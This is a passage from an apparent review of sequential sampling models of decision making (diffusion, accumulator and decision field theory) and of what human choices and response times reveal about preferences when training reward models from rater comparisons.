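dX = (r₁ − r₂ + (w − k)X) dt + dB

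If leak equals inhibition, the last term in the bracket disappears and X follows the diffusion model's equation. If leak and inhibition are also strong, the sum of the totals stays nearly constant, so one total reaches θ when X reaches a fixed boundary. The model then behaves like the diffusion model and has almost the same logistic choice rule.

When leak and inhibition differ, the drift depends on the current value of X. If inhibition is stronger than the leak, it pushes X further in the direction it has already moved, so early evidence counts most, whereas a stronger leak pulls X back, so late evidence counts most. Usher and McClelland tested this by changing which response the stimulus favoured partway through a trial. According to Bogacz and colleagues, some participants gave more weight to early evidence, others to late evidence, and some weighted both equally. Raters who give more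 weight to early evidence would give too much weight to whatever they read first.

The choice rule is then no longer exactly logistic. For fixed boundaries at ±a and v = r₁ − r₂, the odds of picking the first option are

∫₀ᵃ exp(2vx + (k − w)x²) dx / ∫₀ᵃ exp(−2vx + (k − w)x²) dx

which reduces to exp(2av) when k = w. With a = 1, the log-odds at v = 0.5 and v = 2 are 1 and 4 under the logistic rule, 1.17 and 4.56 if the leak exceeds inhibition by 1, and 0.85 and 3.49 if inhibition exceeds the leak by 1. The ratio between the two values stays close to 4 in all three cases, so a Bradley-Terry model could fit any of these raters well by adjusting β.

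The threshold causes a larger departure. The sum y₁ + y₂ settles near (r₁ + r₂)/(k + w), so one total reaches θ when X is about 2θ − (r₁ + r₂)/(k + w) from zero. This distance acts as the boundary a, and it shrinks as r₁ + r₂ grows. With θ = 1 and k = w = 10, a rater picks the better option about 98% of the time when the rewards are 2 and 1, but only about 85% of the time when they are 12 and 11. The Bradley-Terry model makes the same prediction for both pairs because the difference in reward is the same.

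Without leak or inhibition, the totals accumulate independently, and the result is the older race model. Its choices depend on the size of the rewards as well as the difference between them, because when both inputs are strong, one total reaches the threshold before much of the noise has averaged out.

### A race without noise

Brown and Heathcote simplified the race further by removing the noise within a decision altogether. In their linear ballistic accumulator, total i starts at a random level uᵢ between 0 and A, with every level equally likely, and rises in a straight line to the threshold θ. Its speed dᵢ varies from trial to trial, with a Gaussian distribution that has mean rᵢ and standard deviation η. Total i therefore needs the time

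Tᵢ = (θ − uᵢ)/dᵢ

and the first total to reach the threshold determines both the choice and the decision time.

A single total between two boundaries would not work without noise, because errors could come only from trials with negative drift. As Brown and Heathcote point out, the error times would then have a long tail of fast responses instead of slow ones, a pattern nobody observes. Separate totals avoid this because an error happens in the same way as a correct response, when its total reaches the boundary first.

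The model produces fast or slow errors depending on the threshold, θ. Under time pressure, θ is at or near A, the top of the range of starting levels. A total that starts near A then reaches the threshold almost at once, even if it belongs to the wrong response, so errors are fast. When accuracy matters, θ is well above A, and the starting level has less effect. Errors then occur mainly when the right response has an unusually low speed or the wrong one an unusually high speed, and these races tend to finish late.

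Brown and Heathcote fitted the model to Ratcliff and Rouder's brightness data. It reproduced the change from slow to fast errors in all three students, with as many adjustable parameters as they count for the diffusion model. In three experiments in which people told words from non-words, it fitted at least as well as the diffusion model with two fewer parameters. The largest misses, up to 0.09 seconds, were in the slowest tenth of the errors, which made up less than 1% of the data in each condition. Noise within the decision is the main source of errors in the diffusion model, yet a model without that noise describes the same data, so a good fit does not prove a mechanism.

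The choice rule depends on which kind of variation dominates. If all totals start at the same level, the faster one wins, and the probability of picking the first option is

P(c = +1) = Φ((r₁ − r₂)/(η√2))

apart from rare trials on which neither total rises. This is once more Thurstone's rule. If instead the speeds are fixed and θ = A, the probability of picking the better option is

1 − r₂/(2r₁)

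when r₁ is the larger reward. Rewards of 2 and 1 then give 75%, while rewards of 3 and 2 give 67%. Choices in this case depend on the ratio of the rewards and not on their difference, so a Bradley-Terry model would misread even the relative size of two preferences. Real fits lie between these extremes.

### Attention as the source of noise

The models so far take the reward of each option as given. Decision field theory describes how people arrive at an evaluation. Busemeyer and Townsend (1993) developed it in *Decision Field Theory* for choices with uncertain outcomes. A person attends to one attribute at a time, such as the price or quality of a car, compares the options on it, and adds the result to a running preference. The noise comes from attention moving unpredictably between attributes.

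Busemeyer and Diederich (2002), in *Survey of decision field theory*, write the general version as

y(t + h) = S y(t) + C M W(t + h)

Here y is the list of preference totals, one for each option, and h is a short time step. The matrix M holds the value of each option on each attribute, and W holds the attention each attribute receives at that moment. C subtracts the average value of the other options from the value of each option. S determines how much of the earlier preference survives and how strongly the options inhibit one another. Busemeyer and Townsend (1992) show that, for two options, the theory reduces to a diffusion with drift v − sX, where s is a constant rate of growth or decay. This has the same form as the leaky competing accumulator, with s in place of k − w.

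The amount of noise now depends on the pair of answers. Suppose a rater judges answers on accuracy and style, and attends to each half the time. If the first answer is better by m₁ on accuracy and by m₂ on style, the average drift is (m₁ + m₂)/2, and the noise variance is (m₁ − m₂)²/4 per unit of time. With no growth or decay and a threshold of θ, the log-odds of picking the first answer are 2θ times the drift divided by this variance.

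In one pair with θ = 1, the first answer is better by 2 on accuracy and equal on style. In another pair with the same θ, the first answer is better by 3 on accuracy but worse by 1 on style. The average advantage is 1 in both pairs, but the rater picks the first answer 88% of the time in the first pair and only 62% in the second, because attention to style now favors the second answer. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model with a fixed β to these choices would give an advantage for the second pair only a quarter the size of the first, so a difficult trade-off would look like a weak preference.

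Unequal noise can also produce choice patterns that no set of rewards in a Bradley-Terry model can match. Take three answers with these scores on accuracy and style: A has 6 and 0, B has 0 and 4, and C has 0 and 3. The rater picks A over B 52% of the time and B over C 98% of the time, since B matches C on accuracy and beats it on style. In a Bradley-Terry model, the rater would then have to pick A over C more than 98% of the time, but in decision field theory this happens only 54% of the time. Such violations of strong stochastic transitivity are among the anomalies that Busemeyer and Townsend set out to explain.

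### Three or more options

A single total between two boundaries can represent only two options. Accumulator models add another total for each further option, and Brown and Heathcote's model keeps its exact formulas for any number of options. But no simple procedure is as good for several options as Wald's test is for two. Bogacz and colleagues describe a method that comes close, in which the decision maker stops once the leading total is far enough ahead of the runner-up. In their simulations, the leaky competing accumulator approached this method's speed when no total could fall below zero. With ten options, this restriction cut decision time by about a quarter at the same error rate.

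Developers sometimes ask raters to rank several outputs at once. The standard model for rankings is the Plackett-Luce model, which applies Luce's rule repeatedly. The rater picks the best output from the whole set, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For three outputs,

P(1 first, 2 second, 3 third) = exp(βr₁) / (exp(βr₁) + exp(βr₂) + exp(βr₃)) × exp(βr₂) / (exp(βr₂) + exp(βr₃))

The first factor in the ranking model is Luce's rule for a choice among three options. If people violate it when they choose from a set, the model fails at its first step. Roe, Busemeyer and Townsend (2001), in *Multialternative Decision Field Theory*, review three such violations, using cars that differ in quality and economy. Car A has high quality and poor economy, and car B has the reverse.

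In the similarity effect, a new option takes choices mainly from the option it resembles, as in the example of the red and blue buses. In Roe and colleagues' made-up example, 55% of buyers prefer car A to car B. A new car S, almost identical to A, then splits A's buyers, so that A and S get 27.5% each and B keeps its 45%. Luce's rule would keep the odds between A and B at 55 to 45, so if S is as attractive as A, the shares would be 35.5% for A, 35.5% for S and 29% for B. With β = 1, a learner would infer from the choices between two cars that A is better than B by 0.20, but from the choices among three that A is worse by 0.49. The inferred order of A and B reverses even though no buyer's preference between them has changed.

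The attraction effect occurs when a new option makes a similar but better one more popular. Car D is slightly worse than A in both quality and economy, so hardly anyone should buy it. But when D is available, a larger share of people choose A than when the choice is only between A and B. This violates Luce's rule and also a weaker principle, regularity, which holds that adding an option can never raise the probability of choosing another. If a model gives each option a random value, unaffected by the other options, and chooses the highest, it must obey regularity, because a car with the highest value of three also has the highest value in any pair that includes it. The attraction effect therefore rules out Thurstone's model, the Plackett-Luce model, and a race between independent totals, in which adding a total can't make another more likely to finish first.

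The compromise effect is people's tendency to choose an option that lies between two extremes. Car C is between A and B on both attributes, and people are evenly split when they choose between any two of the three cars. Luce's rule then implies that each car gets a third of the choices when all three are available, but in experiments people choose C most often. Roe and colleagues add that this happens even when people see all three cars together before any of the pairs, so new information from the third car can't explain it.

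### How accumulator models produce the three effects

Shifting attention is enough to produce the similarity effect. When a buyer thinks about quality, the totals for the two similar options rise together, and either may reach the threshold first. When the buyer thinks about economy, only the total for the dissimilar option rises. Busemeyer and Diederich calculate an example without leak or inhibition, in which options A and B are nearly identical and C is very different. With a threshold of 1, people pick A over C 58% of the time when B is unavailable. When B is added, C becomes the most popular, with 40% against 31% for A and 29% for B. With a threshold of 2.5, A again has the largest share, with 37% against 29% for C. A developer who asks raters to hurry could therefore change which output they choose most often.

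To produce the attraction effect, decision field theory needs stronger inhibition between similar options. Suppose A and B each receive an average input of +1, while the inferior car D receives −2. A and D inhibit each other, but B is too different from both to inhibit them or be inhibited by them. D's total becomes negative, which reverses its inhibiting effect and raises A's total. If inhibition is half as strong as the leak, A's total settles at 2.67 times B's.

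Bogacz and colleagues reject this mechanism because neurons cannot fire at a negative rate. In their account, inhibition is equally strong between all options, and people value each attribute relative to a reference point, with diminishing returns. An attribute that lies x above the reference point has the value log(1 + 2x).

This explains the compromise effect. Suppose A scores 0.2 and 0.8 on the two attributes, B scores 0.8 and 0.2, and C scores 0.5 on both. With all three available and a reference point of zero, C has a total value of 1.39, compared with 1.29 for each of A and B. When only A and C are available, Bogacz and colleagues assume that the reference point moves to the lower of the two scores on each attribute. Each option is then 0.3 above the reference point on one attribute and equal to it on the other, so neither has an advantage. In their simulations the compromise effect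 takes time to develop, and they cite an experiment from 2000 in which the effect grew with deliberation time.

To explain the attraction effect, one theory needs the extra assumption that inhibition depends on similarity, and the other needs the extra assumption that the reference point moves towards the inferior option. Modellers can adjust either assumption to fit known results, so reproducing the three effects is weaker evidence for the theories than it may seem. Predictions about timing are a better test because the same settings must match people's choices at every stage of deliberation.

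### How reliable the effects are

In 2001 Roe and colleagues considered the attraction effect robust. Their main evidence was a 1982 study by Huber, Payne and Puto. In that study, adding an inferior option raised the share of the similar, better one, whether the better one had been less popular than its rival, equally popular or more popular. Busemeyer and Diederich also call the violations of Luce's rule and of regularity systematic and robust. These judgements are about whether the effects occur, not how large they are. The percentages in the car example are illustrative, not measured.

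In 2014, however, Frederick, Lee and Baskin reported that the attraction effect appeared when numbers described the options but mostly vanished when people saw or experienced an attribute directly. With numbers, people can easily see that D is worse than A on both attributes. A rater who reads three long answers has to work out how they compare, so the attraction effect is less likely there than in a table of cars. The similarity effect doesn't depend on noticing that one option is worse on every attribute, and near-duplicates are common when a language model produces several answers to one prompt.

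## From perception to preference: snacks, money and advertisements, 2010 to 2024

In the experiments that established the diffusion model, every question had a right answer, such as which set a grey square came from or which way most of the dots in a moving cloud were going. A choice between crisps and a chocolate bar has no right answer, so researchers who apply the model to preferences assume that the drift is proportional to the difference in reward. They measure reward separately by asking people how much they would like to eat each snack. An "error" is then a choice of the lower-rated snack, although some of these errors must come from inaccurate ratings.

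The noise also needs a different source, because a photograph of a chocolate bar doesn't change, unlike a cloud of dots moving partly at random. Milosavljevic, Malmaud and colleagues (2010), in *The Drift Diffusion Model can account for the accuracy and reaction time*, suggest that the brain produces the noise as it picks out features of the food one after another, partly at random, recalls how good each has been in the past, and adds up the results. This is close to decision field theory, in which the noise comes from shifting attention.

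### Snacks under time pressure

Milosavljevic and colleagues tested the model on eight hungry students, who rated 50 snacks from −2 to 2 and then made about 750 choices between pairs of snacks in each of two sessions. Pictures of each pair appeared for only 20 milliseconds, and the students answered by moving their eyes to one side. They were told to answer only when sure in one session and as fast as possible in the other. At the end they had to eat the snack they had chosen on a randomly selected trial, which gave them a reason to choose what they liked.

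The table shows the averages, with the model's parameters converted to unit noise and seconds:

| | Answer when sure | Answer fast |
|---|---|---|
| Choices of the higher-rated snack | 83.2% | 75.7% |
| Mean response time | 0.574 | 0.426 |
| Boundary a | 1.02 | 0.60 |
| Drift per rating point | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| Trial-to-trial variation in drift η | 1.29 | 2.18 |

All eight students had a lower boundary under time pressure, while the drift per rating point hardly changed. If we ignore the variation in drift, the log-odds 2av fall from 2.5 to 1.5 per rating point. A Bradley-Terry learner with a fixed β would therefore infer preferences 40% weaker. The variation in drift also seemed to increase, perhaps because a hurried look gives a less accurate impression of a snack, but with eight people the evidence is weak.

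The experiment also tested the assumption that drift is proportional to the difference in reward. Milosavljevic and colleagues estimated a separate drift for each rating difference from 1 to 4, and the estimates lay close to a straight line in both sessions (r² of 0.99 and 0.95). Of the four versions of the model they compared, the one with trial-to-trial variation performed best, and its predictions did not differ detectably from the data. They did not compare it with a model of choices alone.

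### Where people look

People usually look back and forth between two snacks before they choose. Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010), in *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, proposed that the drift depends on where the person is looking. In their attentional drift-diffusion model, with rewards measured in units of drift,

v = r₁ − λr₂ while the person looks at the first option

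v = λr₁ − r₂ while the person looks at the second

λ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the option the person is not looking at. At λ = 1 gaze makes no difference, and the model is the ordinary diffusion model. With λ = 0.3 and rewards of 2 and 1, the drift is 1.7 while the person looks at the better option and −0.4 while they look at the worse one, so the evidence moves towards whichever option they are looking at.

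To test this, 39 students rated 70 snacks from −10 to 10 and made 100 choices each, with no time limit, while a camera tracked their eyes. Krajbich and colleagues fitted the model to half the trials and used it to predict the other half. The best-fitting value of λ was 0.3. In separate fits to each student, the average was 0.52, and 35 of the 39 had λ below 1.

The choices followed a logistic curve closely, and students chose the higher-rated snack 78% of the time, so a Bradley-Terry model would have fitted the choices well. Even with response times included, the attentional model's log-likelihood (−3,704) was only slightly better than the ordinary model's (−3,708). The evidence for the attentional model came mostly from the eye movements. Students tended to choose the snack they had looked at last unless it was much worse than the other, a tendency the ordinary model does not predict. But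 after a correction for the ratings, the attentional model failed to match how the chance of choosing a snack rose with the time spent looking at it.

If gaze does influence choice, it can bias the inferred reward. For a person who spends a share q of the time looking at the first option, the average drift is

(1 + λ)(r₁ − r₂)/2 + (1 − λ)(q − ½)(r₁ + r₂)

The second term favours the option that gets more attention, and it grows with the sum of the rewards. Suppose q = 0.6 and λ = 0.3. If both options have a reward of 2, the extra attention has the same effect as a reward difference of 0.4. If both have a reward of 10, it has the same effect as a difference of 2.2. A constant correction for position cannot remove this bias. Adding the same amount to both rewards also changes the drift, so the zero point of the reward matters, unlike in the Bradley-Terry model.

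The students looked at the left-hand snack first 74% of the time, and those who did so more often also chose the left-hand snack more often (a correlation of 0.38). Krajbich and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove that looking causes choosing. Tavares, Perona and Rangel (2017), in *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making*, tested causation by having people judge which of two lines was closer to a target angle. In one experiment, both lines stayed on the screen until the person had looked at one for at least 0.8 seconds and at the other for at least 0.2. Most people looked longer at the line with the higher minimum, and their choices shifted towards it, as the model predicts.

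Krajbich has since helped to challenge the model for preferences. In *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*, Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen (2026) tested two of its predictions on the 2010 data and several later snack datasets. If gaze multiplies value, the last look should matter more when both snacks are highly rated, but in four datasets it mattered the same amount or less. The model also predicts that people who choose the lower-rated snack will have looked at it for unusually long, but Zylberberg and colleagues found no significant sign of this in any dataset.

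Zylberberg and colleagues propose that people often decide first, then look at the snack they have chosen, and only then press the key. Consistent with this, gaze continued to shift towards the chosen snack even after the key press. But this can't be the whole explanation, because when people looked at each snack only once or twice, a longer first look still made them more likely to choose the snack they saw first. They conclude that gaze probably reflects events both before and after the decision. A model that included both still wrongly predicted that people look longer at the lower-rated snack when they choose it. The size of the attention bias in preferences is therefore uncertain.

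### Two good options

People also choose faster when both options are good. In the 2010 data, response times fell as the sum of the two ratings rose, even after Zylberberg and colleagues had subtracted the effect of the difference. The basic diffusion model can't explain this, because its drift depends only on the difference. In the attentional model, higher rewards make the drift swing more strongly with each look, so the evidence reaches a boundary sooner. Zylberberg and colleagues instead let the noise grow with the sum of the rewards, so that its variance per unit of time is

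1 + γ(r₁ + r₂)

where γ is a constant estimated from the data. Noisier evidence reaches a boundary sooner but is more likely to reach the wrong one. With a = 1 and γ = 0.1, the model gives these values:

| Rewards | Probability of picking the better option | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| 8 and 7 | 0.69 | 0.38 |

The difference in reward is 1 in both pairs. A learner that used only choices would infer a difference about half as large for the second pair as for the first, while one that treated faster choices as a sign of stronger preference would infer a larger difference for the second. Using choices and response times together gives a difference of 1 for both pairs, because the identity v/a = E[c]/E[T] doesn't depend on the amount of noise.

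### Why slow choices are less reliable

A slow choice is more likely than a fast one to conflict with the person's other choices. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, estimated each person's preferences from choices about gambles, delayed payments and sharing money, and checked how many choices agreed with the estimates. For gambles, 89% of the faster half of choices agreed, compared with 80% of the slower half. The gap was 6 to 8 percentage points in the other tasks. When people faced the same gamble twice, their first choice took a median of 2.36 seconds if they later reversed it and 1.4 seconds if they repeated it.

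Slow choices are less consistent partly because people decide more slowly and less predictably when the options are close in value. But slow choices were less consistent even after Konovalov and Krajbich controlled for the estimated difference in reward. Trial-to-trial variation in drift could explain the remaining difference in consistency.

Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, offer another explanation, in which the boundary falls during the decision. They prove that, for a fixed pair of options and symmetric boundaries, later choices are less accurate if and only if the boundary falls over time. If a(t) is the boundary at time t, a choice made at that moment follows

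P(c = +1 | T = t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2v a(t)))

This is a Bradley-Terry model in which β equals 2a(t) and so depends on the decision time. With v = 1 and a(t) = 1/(1 + t), a person picks the better option 79% of the time when answering at t = 0.5 and 62% of the time when answering at t = 3. A learner that uses the same β for both answers gives the slow one too much weight.

Fudenberg and colleagues also explain why a sensible person would lower the boundary. A constant boundary is best only for someone who already knows the size of the difference, as in Wald's test. Suppose instead that the person expects the drift to come from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. After time t, with accumulated evidence X, the person's best estimate of the drift is

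X / (t + 1/s²)

With s = 1, evidence of 1 suggests a drift of 0.5 after one unit of time but only 0.1 after nine. By then the person can be fairly sure that the options are almost equally good. A wrong choice would lose them little, while further thought still takes time, so it makes sense to stop on weaker evidence. Fudenberg and colleagues show that, if each unit of time carries the same penalty, the best boundary eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The boundary need not fall at every moment, but accuracy averaged over many pairs of options always declines with decision time.

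The formula 1/(g + ht), with constants g and h, approximates this boundary. Fudenberg and colleagues found that it described more people's behaviour than a constant or exponentially falling boundary did. But Milosavljevic and colleagues found that an exponentially falling boundary improved only their simplest model, and added nothing once drift and starting point could vary from trial to trial. Falling boundaries and trial-to-trial variability predict similar data, so slow errors alone don't show that people lower their boundaries. The theory also depends on the cost of time being constant. Fudenberg and colleagues show that if this cost can vary in any way over time, optimal stopping is consistent with almost any pattern of choices and response times.

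### Inferring preferences from response times

At the moment of choice, the evidence equals the boundary. An observer who knows a and s, and sees a choice c at time T, can therefore estimate the chooser's drift as

ca / (T + 1/s²)

A fast choice indicates a strong preference, and an even stronger one if the chooser is cautious. Response times also depend on reading speed, age and many other things, so Konovalov and Krajbich asked whether response times contain enough information to compare one person's preferences with another's.

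In one experiment, 61 people first decided whether to accept a gamble with equal chances of winning $12 and losing $7.50. Someone who minds losing a dollar 1.6 times as much as they enjoy winning one would be indifferent. Forty-four people refused, which shows only that their loss aversion was above 1.6. But those who refused faster tended to be more averse to losses, as measured by all 30 of their choices (a rank correlation of 0.43). Among the 17 who accepted, the correlation was similar (0.41) but not statistically significant. In the other datasets, Konovalov and Krajbich picked a few questions that most people answered the same way. Among those who gave the common answer, the correlations between response times and preferences ranged from 0.50 to 0.84.

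Konovalov and Krajbich then ignored the choices and used only response times. A single response time can show only how close a person is to indifference, not which option they prefer. But if the prize in a gamble goes up, people who were inclined to accept become faster and people who were inclined to refuse become slower. They fitted a diffusion model to the times by adding, for each trial, the probabilities of the two possible responses at the observed time. With the same boundary and non-decision time for everyone, the correlations between these estimates and those from choices were between 0.36 and 0.57.

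Konovalov and Krajbich did better with a much cruder method. They took each person's slowest 10% of trials, calculated the preferences that would make the person indifferent on each, and averaged the results. These averages had correlations of 0.44 to 0.71 with estimates from choices. Very slow responses occur almost only near indifference, while fast ones can occur whether a preference is weak or strong. Fitting the diffusion model separately to each person gave correlations from 0.09 to 0.74, and in one dataset the method failed for 16 of 39 people, probably because they had made too few choices. All these comparisons used the estimates from choices as the standard, so they can't show whether adding response times to choices would improve the estimates. Most decisions also took only one to three seconds.

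People seem to make similar inferences about one another. In *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences*, Gates, Callaway and colleagues (2021) showed 415 people videos in which someone took 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds to choose between the hidden contents of two bowls. Viewers then rated how strongly the person preferred the chosen item, on a scale from 0 to 50. Ratings fell by about 2.9 points for each extra second, in line with a diffusion model inverted by Bayes' rule. About one viewer in ten ignored the time and always gave the highest rating.

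A second experiment, with 478 people, tested whether viewers could use decision times to predict a new choice. If someone picks A over B in 3 seconds and A over C in 9, the choices alone don't rank B and C, but the slower second choice suggests that C was closer to A, and so better than B. Viewers' average answer was 58 on a scale where 50 meant B and C were equally likely and 100 meant C was very likely. When the person had picked B over A quickly and C over A slowly, the average was 64.5 in favour of B. The model predicts equally confident answers in the two cases, so it doesn't fully describe how people reason. When the choices alone were enough to rank B and C, the averages were between 72 and 75.

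Gates and colleagues also told viewers whether the person in the video was feeling cautious or careless, which the model represents as a high or low boundary. With s = 1 and a = 2, the formula gives a drift of 0.5 for a choice after 3 units of time and 0.2 for one after 9. With a = 1, it gives 0.25 and 0.1, so a fast choice is weaker evidence of a strong preference when the person is careless. Viewers took the person's caution into account. A learner that interprets raters' response times needs the same information, because otherwise it will treat hasty choices as evidence of strong preferences.

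### Predicting new choices

A stricter test is whether response times help predict choices that were not used to fit the model. Clithero (2018), in *Improving out-of-sample predictions using response times*, compared a diffusion model fitted to choices and response times with the standard logistic model fitted to choices alone, and found that the diffusion model predicted better. In its basic form, the diffusion model has the same logistic choice rule, so any advantage must come from using response times to estimate the parameters. Reward-learning researchers later reused data from such snack experiments to simulate learning from choices and response times.

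*Using Process Data to Improve Choice Predictions* also reports, from a series of experiments on consumer choice, that the diffusion model predicted better than a logistic model that used only choices. The improvement was larger for predicting the choices of new consumers than for predicting further choices by the same ones. This matters for reward learning because a reward model has to predict the preferences of people who did not supply its data.

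Chiong, Shum and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Choice and Response Time Data*, applied the model outside the laboratory, to users' responses and response times in more than 230,000 showings of video advertisements for smartphone apps. Their model is a leaky diffusion with two stages, to suit the way phones display advertisements. If a video has to play before the user can respond, for example, evidence can build up during the wait. A user who has already decided will then respond as soon as the phone allows it, and if the model counted time only from that moment, the decision would wrongly appear very fast.

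Adding response times to the choices improved the estimates of how much users liked the advertised apps. The estimated rewards also correlated with measures of ad engagement that Chiong and colleagues had not used to fit the model. These measures recorded what users did on their own phones, unsupervised and outside any experiment, whereas the snack experiments usually checked the model against a rating or another choice by the same person in the same session.

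## What choices and response times can identify, 2014 to 2021

A model can predict new choices well and still be wrong about how strongly people prefer one option to another, because different combinations of drift, boundary and noise can produce the same data. For example, doubling all three leaves choice probabilities and decision times unchanged.

All sequential sampling models have this property, as Donkin, Brown and Heathcote noted in *The overconstraint of response time models* (2009). Fixing one quantity in one experimental condition removes the ambiguity. But researchers who use the diffusion model usually set the noise to 1 in every condition, which adds the assumption that the noise never changes. Donkin and colleagues refitted data from a task in which people detected stimuli at five levels of contrast, and found that models could fit better without such extra assumptions, even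 after a strict penalty for the added parameters.

In reward learning, assuming equal noise across comparisons can distort the inferred preferences. Suppose a rater has drift v = 2 and boundary a = 1 for both a pair of short answers and a pair of long ones, but the noise is 1 for the short pair and 2 for the long pair. A learner that sets the noise to 1 for both would recover v = 2 for the short pair but v = 1 and a = 0.5 for the long pair, halving the rater's estimated preference there. If the rater is equally cautious with both pairs, the learner should hold the boundary constant and let the noise vary, which would recover a drift of 2 for both.

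Even with the scale fixed, choices give only the product av, through the log-odds L = 2av, while decision times add the ratio v/a = E[c]/E[T]. Multiplying the product by the ratio gives

v² = L E[c] / (2E[T])

This estimate works less well when errors are rare. *Parameter identifiability in evidence-accumulation models*, a simulation study from 2025, found that low error rates make the parameters of both the diffusion model and the linear ballistic accumulator hard to identify. The diffusion model's formulas suggest why. When a rater almost never errs, the choices show only that av is large, while the mean decision time is close to a/v and its variance close to a/v³. If t0 is also unknown, the mean and variance of the response times give only two equations for three unknowns (a, v and t0), and only finer details of the distribution can separate them. The learner therefore needs a good estimate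 of t0 to measure strong preferences.

### Can the models fit any data?

Jones and Dzhafarov (2014) proved in *Unfalsifiability and Mutual Translatability of Major Modeling Schemes for Choice Reaction Time* that the diffusion model and the linear ballistic accumulator can fit any data if the rate of evidence accumulation can vary from trial to trial without restriction.

A ballistic accumulator, in which evidence rises in a straight line without noise, can match any set of choices and response times if its speeds can follow any distribution. Suppose the totals for both options start at zero and the threshold is 1. If a rater picks the first option after 2 seconds, a speed of 0.5 for the first total and 0 for the second reproduces that answer. An answer after 4 seconds needs a speed of 0.25. Repeating this for every answer gives a distribution of speeds that matches the data. A diffusion model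 can do the same if its noise becomes negligible. To match several conditions at once, the modeller must also let the distribution of speeds change with instructions that are supposed to affect only caution.

Heathcote, Wagenmakers and Brown replied in *The Falsifiability of Actual Decision-Making Models* that this is why nobody had proposed such a model in more than half a century. Smith, Ratcliff and McKoon objected in the same year that a model with almost no diffusion is no longer a diffusion model. In the standard version, noise within each decision causes most of the variation in response times. Ratcliff had also shown in 2002 that the standard version fails to fit some invented but plausible data.

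Jones (2021), in *Flexibility of Evidence-Accumulation Models under Practical Constraints*, then accepted most of the restrictions the critics wanted. The distribution of speeds had to have a single peak and stay the same when instructions changed, and the diffusion model had to keep a minimum amount of noise. In simulations based on real data, a diffusion model with a fixed starting point, a flexible distribution of drifts and the same amount of noise as the standard model could still closely imitate the standard model, in which the starting point varies.

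The critics seem right that the standard models are testable, since these models specify the shape of each distribution. But a good fit is weak evidence about which quantity varies from trial to trial. When rewards are inferred with a Bradley-Terry model, variation in drift makes strong preferences look too strong relative to weak ones, while variation in the starting point makes them look too weak. To correct this distortion, a developer would have to assume which kind of variation the raters have.

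### A blind test of the estimates

*The Quality of Response Time Data Inference* (Dutilh, Annis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether experts could infer which changes experimenters had made to a task. Twenty students each judged about 2,800 times whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right. The experimenters varied the difficulty, asked for either speed or accuracy, and in some blocks made one direction twice as common as the other. From these data they built 14 datasets. The two conditions in each dataset differed in difficulty, caution, bias, some combination of these, or not at all.

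Seventeen teams analysed the datasets without knowing how the conditions differed. For each dataset, they judged whether drift, caution, bias and non-decision time were higher in one condition than in the other. No two teams used the same procedure, but on average 71% of their answers were right. A team that always answered "no difference" would have scored 52%.

Teams that used the diffusion model averaged 74% when the model left out trial-to-trial variation and 73% when it included it, while teams that used the linear ballistic accumulator averaged 66%. Two teams that fitted no model, relying on summary statistics and their knowledge of how such models behave, averaged 74%. The best score, 84%, came from an extension of the EZ-diffusion formulas that allows a biased starting point. For a simple experiment like this, the more complex methods had no clear advantage.

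The wrong answers differed by type of model. When the instructions changed from speed to accuracy, diffusion models tended to show a longer non-decision time as well as a wider boundary, while ballistic models tended to show faster evidence accumulation. Dutilh and colleagues point out that some of these answers may be correct, because people who want to be accurate may try harder or check their finger before pressing the button. If a longer non-decision time counts as correct, the average score of the simple diffusion models rises to 83% and that of the ballistic models falls to 56%. The experiment can't determine which scoring is right.

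For reward learning, mistaking caution for drift is worse than mistaking it for non-decision time, because the learner interprets drift as reward. *Same model, different conclusions* found a likely cause of this problem in the ballistic accumulator. In its simulations, differences in threshold were practically unidentifiable, because a change in the threshold could look like a change in the overall speed of the totals. Suppose both totals start at zero. With rewards of 2 and 1 and a threshold of 1, the better option's total, moving at its average speed, reaches the threshold at time 0.5. With rewards of 3 and 2 and a threshold of 1.5, it also gets there at 0.5, and the difference between the two speeds is the same. A learner could easily confuse a cautious rater who likes both options with a less cautious rater who likes both less.

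Holding the average speed constant across conditions solves this problem, but it removes some of the freedom that Donkin and colleagues had argued for and can change the conclusions about other quantities, such as non-decision time. Even with such constraints, the ballistic accumulator and the diffusion model led to different conclusions from the same data.

### Preferences without assumptions about the noise

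Alós-Ferrer and colleagues avoid most of these difficulties by trying to identify only which option a rater prefers, without assuming anything about the shape of the noise. Choices alone are not enough to identify this preference, because a rater may slightly prefer one option most of the time and strongly prefer the other the rest of the time.

Let D be the difference in reward between the first and second options as the rater feels it at the moment of choice. D varies from one choice to the next, and its average is the true difference, r₁ − r₂. The rater picks the first option if D is positive and the second if it is negative. The central assumption is that response time is a decreasing function of the size of D. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call this the chronometric function. Its exact form can be unknown, but it must be the same whichever option the rater picks.

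Let p be the probability of picking the first option. Let F₊(t) be the proportion of first-option choices that the rater has made by time t, and F₋(t) the same for the second option. The data reveal that the first option is at least as good as the second if

(1 − p) F₋(t) ≤ p F₊(t) for every t

The left side is the probability that the rater has picked the second option by time t, and the right side is the same probability for the first option. So at every t, the first option is at least as likely to have been picked as the second. If it is also strictly more likely at some t, it is strictly better.

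Suppose a rater gives 100 answers to each of two pairs and picks the first option 60 times in both. The table shows the cumulative counts:

| Time | Pair 1, first option | Pair 1, second option | Pair 2, first option | Pair 2, second option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 15 | 14 | 15 | 25 |
| 4 seconds | 40 | 30 | 40 | 35 |
| 8 seconds | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

In pair 1, the first option is ahead at every time shown. If it is also ahead between those times, it is the better option, even though choices of the second tend to be faster (35% of them take at most 2 seconds, compared with 25% of choices of the first). In pair 2, the second option is ahead at 2 seconds. The rater may feel strongly about it when choosing it that quickly, so we can't tell from the data which option is better on average.

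The proof uses the fact that an answer by time t means that D exceeds a certain size. If the first option is never behind, then for any size s, D is above +s at least as often as it is below −s. The average of D is

E[D] = ∫₀^∞ [P(D > s) − P(D < −s)] ds

and every term in this integral is zero or positive, so the average cannot be negative.

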